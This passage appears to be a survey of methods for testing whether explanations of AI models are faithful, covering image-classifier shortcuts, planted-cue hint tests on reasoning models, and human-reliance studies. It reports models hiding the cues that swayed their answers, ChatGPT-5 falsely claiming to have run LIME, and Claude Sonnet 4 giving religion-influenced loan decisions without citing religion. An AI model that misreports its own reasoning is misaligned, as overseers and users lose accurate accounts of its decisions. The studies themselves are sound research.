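A model can rely on the same evidence throughout a class even if that evidence has nothing to do with the class, and a faithful explanation can show this. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that recognised many horse images by a copyright tag.

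The classifier learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures came from one online collection and carried that collection's tag near the bottom edge. LRP heatmaps of these pictures highlighted the tag. In one example, the classifier stopped recognising a horse when the researchers removed the tag. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a sports car, the answer changed to "horse". This reliance on the tag was not apparent from the test results. The classifier's average precision for horses was 80.5%, almost the same as the 81.6% of a deep neural network that relied on the animals and not the tag.

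The heatmaps were faithful, because editing the tag had the effect they implied. They were also alike across the tagged pictures. The tag is always in roughly the same place, so even a position-by-position measure of same-class consistency would probably give them a good score. The same classifier recognised almost every boat by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Same-class consistency can show that a model has a general rule for a class, but not that the rule is sound.

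### Spectral relevance analysis

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Estimate how many clusters the links form, and assign each heatmap to a cluster.
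5. Inspect the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster to find out what strategy they share.

Step 4 uses the matrix

$$L=D-W$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each heatmap's links. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose that there are four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. There is now only one zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, using a normalised version of $L$.

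For horses, SpRAy found four strategies. One cluster showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. SpRAy also found that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the uniform blue padding that made their pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

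SpRAy only sorts heatmaps. A person still has to recognise what a cluster has in common and decide whether it is a legitimate reason. That is easy for a copyright tag and harder for a rider, who often appears with a horse but isn't part of one. Someone should then edit the suspected feature to check whether the model uses it. SpRAy also compares heatmaps by position, so it may miss a tag that appears in different places. If a model used one shortcut for every picture in a class, there might be only one cluster and no jump to reveal the shortcut.

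For shortcuts that affect a whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated the ratio of average positive attribution per pixel outside the object to the average inside it. The ratio was high for the older classifier's boats and aeroplanes. It is useful for finding problems in a model, but risky as a score for explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that such location scores mix plausibility with faithfulness. A method that always highlights the horse would score well even when the classifier uses the tag.

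### Planting a shortcut

To test explanation methods properly, researchers can plant a shortcut themselves and confirm that the model uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They then measured

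$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\left[f(x\text{ with the signal})=c\mid f(x)\ne c\right]$$

where $c$ is the class with the planted signal and $x$ is an image without it. If adding the tag changes the answer to $c$ in 90 of 100 such images, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table shows how similar the heatmaps are, measured with SSIM, for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. A good method should have a high value in the first row and low values in the others.

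| What the test compares | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal models' heatmaps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut and normal models' heatmaps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
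| Normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps were more similar to the map of the tag (0.76) than the shortcut model's were (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

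The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. The numbers clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, because values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The other methods' heatmaps differed between the two models. But heatmaps from two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, and a user with one model has nothing to compare it with.

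They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the participants had trained a model before. Some of them learned in advance about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut.

| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
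| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but only those who saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the model. Concept scores measure how much the prediction of a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has named.

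### Information that people cannot see

A trained classifier may detect differences in heatmaps that people miss. For each kind of shortcut, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 models with the shortcut planted and 100 without it. They used explanations from 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it to train a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model has the shortcut. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and 0.5 is chance level.

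The models classified simple computer-generated shapes. On one dataset, 3dshapes, heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.987 and 1.00. The classifier was almost as accurate on images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes, even though a person would see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps for those images.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain information about shortcuts even when users don't know what to look for. But the classifier learned from 140 labeled models, 70 of which had the shortcut it had to detect. A user with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The classifier may also have learned incidental effects of the altered training, in which case a high EDS wouldn't mean that the heatmaps show the shortcut.

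Their results also cast doubt on the SSIM scores. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct answer, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so SSIM may depend heavily on how an evaluator scales the heatmaps.

### FunnyBirds: removing whole parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether an explanation correctly ranks several legitimate features, whereas planted tags test whether it finds one suspicious feature. The dataset has 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and a program can redraw any bird without one of its parts. Half of the 50,000 training images went through a step that randomly removed parts, so a bird without a beak isn't unfamiliar to the model. This avoids a major weakness of ordinary deletion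 tests, which can produce images unlike any the model was trained on.

The benchmark scores three properties from 0 to 1:

- Completeness: the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction, removing them changes it, and unimportant parts are not highlighted.
- Correctness: parts with higher attributions cause larger drops in the model's score when the program removes them.
- Contrastivity: explanations for two different species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each of them.

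For correctness, the program adds up the attributions within each part and computes

$$\text{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\rho_n$ is the Spearman correlation between the five totals and the five actual drops. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and ranks the others correctly, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A score of 0.5 means no correlation on average.

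| Model and explanation method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, its own heatmaps | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the best overall score of the 24 combinations that Hesse and colleagues tested. Correctness was generally the weakest property. Even the highest correctness score, 0.79, corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58. Methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Grad-CAM did much better on one network than on another, so a good result depends on the network as well as the method. ProtoPNet's low correctness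 is partly due to the boxes around its matches.

### OSCAR: comparing models across a dataset

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. A network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and may use it to predict a disease that was more common in one sex in the training data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR to find the image regions involved. It compares three models:

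- the model under test
- a baseline model for the same task, trained on data with a balanced mix of the sexes
- a model that predicts sex

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. This gives one ranking per model. It then measures how closely the test model's ranking follows the sex model's, after accounting for what both share with the baseline. If $r_{TS}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are the correlations between the test model ($T$), the sex model ($S$) and the baseline ($B$), this partial correlation is

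$$\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 give a result of 0.76. Plotting each region's contribution to the total gives a map of the suspected shortcut.

| Task | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs of faces | 0.85–0.97 |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | 0.76–0.92 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | 0.89 |

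These values come from extremely unbalanced training data. In the first two tasks, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between sex and the label, so the test model was learning something very close to sex classification, and high correlations are unsurprising. The correlations fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces as Achara and colleagues added more exceptions, which is better evidence. A probe that detects sex in a model's internal features was a less reliable guide. On X-rays, its score for one network barely changed between the unbalanced model (0.924) and the balanced one (0.909), where 1 is perfect. For the other network, it fell from 0.877 to 0.758. Even the balanced models stored information about sex, so finding it inside a model doesn't show that the model depends on it.

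The researchers also reduced the influence of the suspected regions when the model made predictions. In one network trained on faces, the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and hair colour rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps, it stayed at about 21%, which suggests that OSCAR had found regions that mattered. On X-rays, the lowest group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other.

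OSCAR requires labels for the attribute it tests, so someone must already suspect that attribute. The images must also be aligned, as faces and brain scans can be. Because OSCAR uses the median over all images, it can miss a shortcut that affects only some of them. For example, the horse tag appeared in a fifth of the pictures of one class, so it would barely change the median rank of its corner. SpRAy is better suited to such cases.

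### What a planted answer leaves open

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the trained model. Whoever creates the data knows the first set but has to find out the second. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from artificial data are reliable only for models built by hand, because many different models can fit the same data. A handmade model removes this uncertainty, but a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a trained network.

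*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that don't predict the shape, and treats the shape as the correct explanation. A heatmap that highlights the background is then clearly wrong. But a network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a heatmap that highlighted only that corner would score lower even though it was faithful to the network.

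Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, like Hesse and colleagues, therefore measure a part's importance as the drop in the trained model's score when they remove only that part. This can be misleading when parts can replace one another. Suppose a model's score is 0.9 if it sees a bird's beak, its tail or both, and 0.1 if it sees neither. Removing either part alone doesn't change the score, so both have an importance of 0. SHAP would give each part 0.4. The benchmark would count SHAP as wrong, although the model depends on seeing at least one of the two. Such cases may be common in FunnyBirds, because the 50 species use few of the 2,592 possible combinations and a few parts can be enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model in which each part acts alone.

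Results on artificial images also may not apply to real ones. Hesse and colleagues' results barely changed when they tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but they still recommend testing on natural photographs too. Cardozo and colleagues found large differences even between two sets of simple shapes. When the planted shortcut was a small square, influential training examples did better than heatmaps on one set (0.887 to 0.799) but worse on the other (0.675 to 1.00).

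## Language models that explain their own answers

Most of the explanations in the earlier tests came from separate methods that analyse a model. A language model can also explain its own answer in the same response. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model produces this explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer.

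### Deciding whether two records match

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera that two shops list differently. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using ten datasets. The models explained each answer with an attribution score for every feature and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. A feature was either a whole field, such as the product name, or a single word. If a model classifies a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 as different cameras, for example, it might give the two names the highest scores and propose changing "D850" to "D750".

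The researchers tried three prompts. One only described the task, one asked for step-by-step reasoning and one included ten worked examples. All three specified the format of the explanation but not how to compute the scores.

The study used Kendall's tau to check whether the attributions stayed consistent when the prompt changed. Tau is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings put one pair in five in opposite orders. A new prompt may also change how the model decides, so different rankings don't prove that either explanation is wrong.

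Faithfulness was a deletion test. The researchers removed the top 10% to 90% of features and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, which combines how many of the matches it finds and how many of its reported matches are right. For counterfactuals, they showed the edited records to the model and computed

$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x')\ne f(x)]$$

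where $D$ is the set of record pairs, $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $f$ is the model's answer.

They compared the self-explanations with three existing methods that query the model repeatedly. LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records, and MINUN looks for the shortest edit that reverses the answer. CERTA produces both kinds of explanation by copying values from other records until the answer changes.

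| Measure | Self-explanations | Methods that query the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Deletion area, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Validity, whole fields (higher is better) | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

Part of this advantage comes from how CERTA and LEMON work. CERTA checks its edits against the model and keeps only those that change the answer, so its validity was 1 on every dataset. LEMON ranks features by masking or replacing them, which is similar to the deletion test. A model that writes its own explanation gets no such feedback. Even so, a user who followed the models' own advice about which fields to change would have failed to reverse the answer in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

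### Do the two kinds of explanation agree?

If an attribution and a counterfactual both describe the same decision, the edit should change features with high scores. Teofili and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{FCA}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\Delta(x)}\phi_i}{\sum_i\phi_i}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of features that the counterfactual changes and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Suppose the two camera names have attributions of 0.6 and 0.7, and the two sensor descriptions have 0.2 and 0. Changing the first name to match the second gives $0.6/1.5$, or 0.40. This looks low even though the two explanations agree perfectly, because changing one of two conflicting names is enough.

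For whole fields, average FCA was 0.72–0.78 for ChatGPT-5, 0.28–0.43 for Claude and 0.06–0.34 for Llama, depending on the prompt. The paper's text describes Claude as having the higher agreement, which contradicts these figures. For single words, no average was above 0.25.

The correlation between the models' scores for fields and their scores for the words in those fields was also weak, and often close to zero. CERTA did only somewhat better, with an average tau of 0.15 to 0.35, so this weakness isn't specific to self-explanations.

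The researchers also asked each model 20 times how it had computed its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, but in some responses it wrote that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". LIME needs many separate runs of the model, so ChatGPT-5 could not have run it while writing a single response. Claude consistently described a simple rule of thumb and wrote that it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama named a different procedure from one record to the next. These accounts are themselves self-explanations, so Claude's consistency doesn't prove that it used the rule it described.

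### A cheaper search

Self-explanations need only one call to the model, while the other methods need many, especially to score single words. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid called Ellmer:

1. Ask the model for attributions with all three prompts.
2. Take the $k$ highest-scoring features from each response and keep the $k$ that occur most often.
3. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN, but let it change only those features.
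4. If the attributions of the selected features add up to less than 0.5, increase $k$ and try again.

They start with half of the fields, or with five words. The version that uses CERTA differed from CERTA itself in faithfulness by only 0.01 on average. Over all experiments, the full methods kept a small but significant lead. The paper reports token savings of one to two orders of magnitude in its results section, but up to one order of magnitude in its abstract.

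Ellmer uses self-explanations only as suggestions and checks them against the model. The main risk is that all three prompts miss an important feature, because the search may then never test it. The good results suggest that this was uncommon on these datasets and that the models, though they often ranked features badly, still included the important ones near the top.

### Edits that should reverse the answer

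Researchers have also tested counterfactuals in other tasks. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only when classifying film reviews, and that Falcon did not do well on any task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often produce edits that reverse their own answers. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the reversal rate, after accounting for the dataset, model family and prompt.

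A successful edit shows that the model can predict its own answer to the new text, which it may do without any insight into its reasoning. Anyone can predict that changing "a wonderful film" to "a terrible film" will change almost every classifier's answer. Larger models may do better simply because they are better at the task. The same study found that larger models' edits also overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, which fits this explanation as well as it fits better self-knowledge. Small edits are more informative than large ones, since a model could reverse nearly any answer by replacing the whole text.

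### The hint test

Another test introduces a reason for the model's answer, much as researchers add a tag to training images to create a shortcut. The tester asks each question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular answer, and selects the cases where the model switches to that answer. The cue presumably caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues swayed language models even though the models' written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

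Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, some of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The score is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the cued answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

The five cues that consisted of added text accounted for 10,276 switches. Scores averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

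These figures come from a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Young also used a second procedure that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
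| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is among the least acknowledged cues in one column and among the most acknowledged in the other. Many responses probably mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% here. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

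Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Every model recorded its decision to follow a user's preference more often when the prompt stated the preference than when the model had to infer it.

The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning mentioned the cue but the final answer did not in 55.4% of 10,506 switches, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%. A user who reads only the final answer would see no mention of the cue in about two thirds of the switches.

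### What silence about the cue leaves open

Failing to mention a cue that changed the answer is a serious omission, but the reasons an explanation does give may still have influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short explanation has to leave out some of what influenced a large network.

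They examined cases that fail the hint test and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer of a small Llama model in 60% of the cases, so the reasoning was more than decoration. They then separated two ways in which a cue can act. If $p(x,c)$ is the probability of the cued answer given the question $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ are the question with the cue and the reasoning it led to, the two effects are

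$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

averaged over all questions. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. If adding the cue while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the original question but inserting the new reasoning raises it to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. For a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models and all three tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

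The cue thus worked partly by changing the written argument, so the argument was not only a justification added afterwards. This may not reassure a reader, because an argument slanted towards the professor's answer can influence the final choice and still leave out why the model argued that way.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the cue:

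$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the cued answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the cue. For one model given the professor cue, the metric reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses. For cues hidden in metadata or a visual pattern, it hardly rose in the small models. The researchers take the rise as a sign of incomplete explanations and the flat curves as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

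But the measure rises with $k$ whenever the model has any chance of mentioning the cue. If 2 of 10 responses mention it, the measure is 0.20 for one response and 0.78 for five. A model that mentions a cue 10% of the time at random would reach about 0.81 with 16 responses, while one that does so 0.1% of the time would reach less than 0.02. Different starting rates could therefore produce both kinds of curve. Users also normally see one response rather than the best of 16.

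The hint test has other weak points. A model that wavers between two answers may switch to the cued one by chance, in which case it is accurate not to mention the cue. Judges also make mistakes. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The test also covers only the influence that the tester planted, so a model that mentions the cue passes even if the rest of its explanation is wrong.

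### Predicting the model from its explanation

A simulation test doesn't need a planted cue. An observer reads the model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answer to a related question. The observer can be a person, but a language model is cheaper. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation helps:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

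NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, it removes 30% of the errors, so the NSG is 0.30.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five language models as observers. The questions covered seven subjects, such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations from every model helped the observers predict its answers, with an NSG between 0.11 and 0.37. The average NSG was 0.06 for moral dilemmas and 0.43 for diabetes. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer.

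An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Self-explanations gave a higher NSG in all five model families, so they do seem to contain information specific to the model. But another model's explanation achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so a high NSG is mostly not evidence of self-knowledge.

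Automated observers can also score well without help from explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and no information about the classifier, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly.

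One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the observer has to predict "Class 1" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can undermine this by revealing the name. In their tests, an "explanation" that only stated the name of the predicted class beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a control, using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several observers.

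### Explanations that an agent writes about another model

In some systems, a language model explains a different model by calling tools such as SHAP and turning their output into readable text. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 41 scenarios for such systems. The models being explained play Crafter, a survival game. One aims to find diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. In each scenario, a user asks a question such as why the player makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

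To score an answer, a language model derives five predictions from it. If the answer is that the player is trying to get iron, one prediction might be that the player will do something else once the iron is gone. A program edits the game to test each prediction, runs the player and checks whether the prediction was correct. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The researchers' own system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims and tests them on the player in a similar way before writing the final version. It scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing approach. A version that reconsidered its draft without testing the claims scored 0.18, though its text was almost as fluent. FAX has an advantage because it checks claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses. The researchers also didn't test another system with the same number of extra queries but without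 tying those queries to particular claims.

Kim and colleagues warn that a score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. The evaluator writes different tests for each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a long-term plan. The evaluator can also derive a bad prediction from a true statement. The score is useful for comparing systems under the same evaluator, but only alongside a measure of how informative each explanation is to the user.

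They chose an unusual game because familiar data can hide the problem Poché and colleagues describe. On three common tabular datasets, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71, and the model without access fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its results table.

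### Like cases and like reasons

Same-class consistency requires a model to give the same written reasons for similar cases and to answer in line with them. Mayne and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 failed to do this when a car could either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle applies equally to both cases, so it can't be the whole reason for either answer.

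Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search systematically for attributes that affect a model's decisions but that its explanations rarely mention. Their program creates two versions of an application that differ in one attribute and records which versions the model accepts. It flags the attribute if decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

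Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and a minor concern in the approval, and mentioned religion in neither. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the contradiction. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

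Models can also fail to follow their stated reasons when someone asks about them directly. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) asked models why a text was toxic and then checked whether their later responses fit those reasons. Three of the four models often gave inconsistent responses. The fourth and largest, Llama 70B, did so less often.

A single reversed decision may be due to chance, so it is not always evidence of a false explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that changes in spacing or punctuation can also affect its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting reversals in both directions over many cases, since random changes should roughly cancel out. For a single pair of prompts, an evaluator could run each prompt several times and compare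 the difference in answers between the two with the variation in answers to each.

These tests compare only nearly identical cases. The framework of Dasgupta and colleagues is better suited to a whole class of cases, such as loan applications, because it allows a model to have several good reasons for the same decision. It tests whether cases with the same explanation get the same answer. To apply it, an evaluator would have to decide when two differently worded reasons are the same. Similar wording is not enough, since "debt is too high" and "debt is high but manageable" share most of their words but support opposite decisions.

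## Do explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors?

Automated observers are inexpensive to run, but Poché and colleagues showed that they can predict a model's answers without using its explanations. Testing whether explanations help people requires experiments with people, which measure how well participants predict the model, how they respond to its right and wrong advice, and how much they trust it.

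### Prediction, reliance and trust

Prediction accuracy is the share of new inputs for which a person correctly guesses the model's output, whether or not that output is right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a complete example and guesses what the model will do after a change to the input.

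Two rates describe how people respond to advice:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

Studies usually measure self-reported trust by asking participants how strongly they agree that they can rely on the system, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaging the ratings. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust with surveys and questionnaires.

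Trust can rise while decisions get worse. In this invented example, people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 60 times:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 66 |
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |

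The explanations lead people to accept 82 pieces of advice instead of 64, and most of the additional 18 are wrong. If 90% of the advice were right and the rates of over- and under-reliance stayed the same, the explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to 84. At these rates, explanations increase the number of correct decisions only when more than 75% of the advice is right. A study that reports only decision accuracy may therefore favour explanations that just make people more compliant, if the model is accurate enough.

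People can also accept wrong advice without being misled by it. Suppose that 10 of the 28 people who accepted wrong advice had already chosen the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used newer measures that account for this by having participants answer before and after seeing the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. If the other 30 people in the example started with the right answer and 12 kept it, their relative self-reliance is 12/30, or 0.40. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct when the advice is right.

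### HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

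The table shows results for bird photographs. Guessing would give 25% in the last row.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
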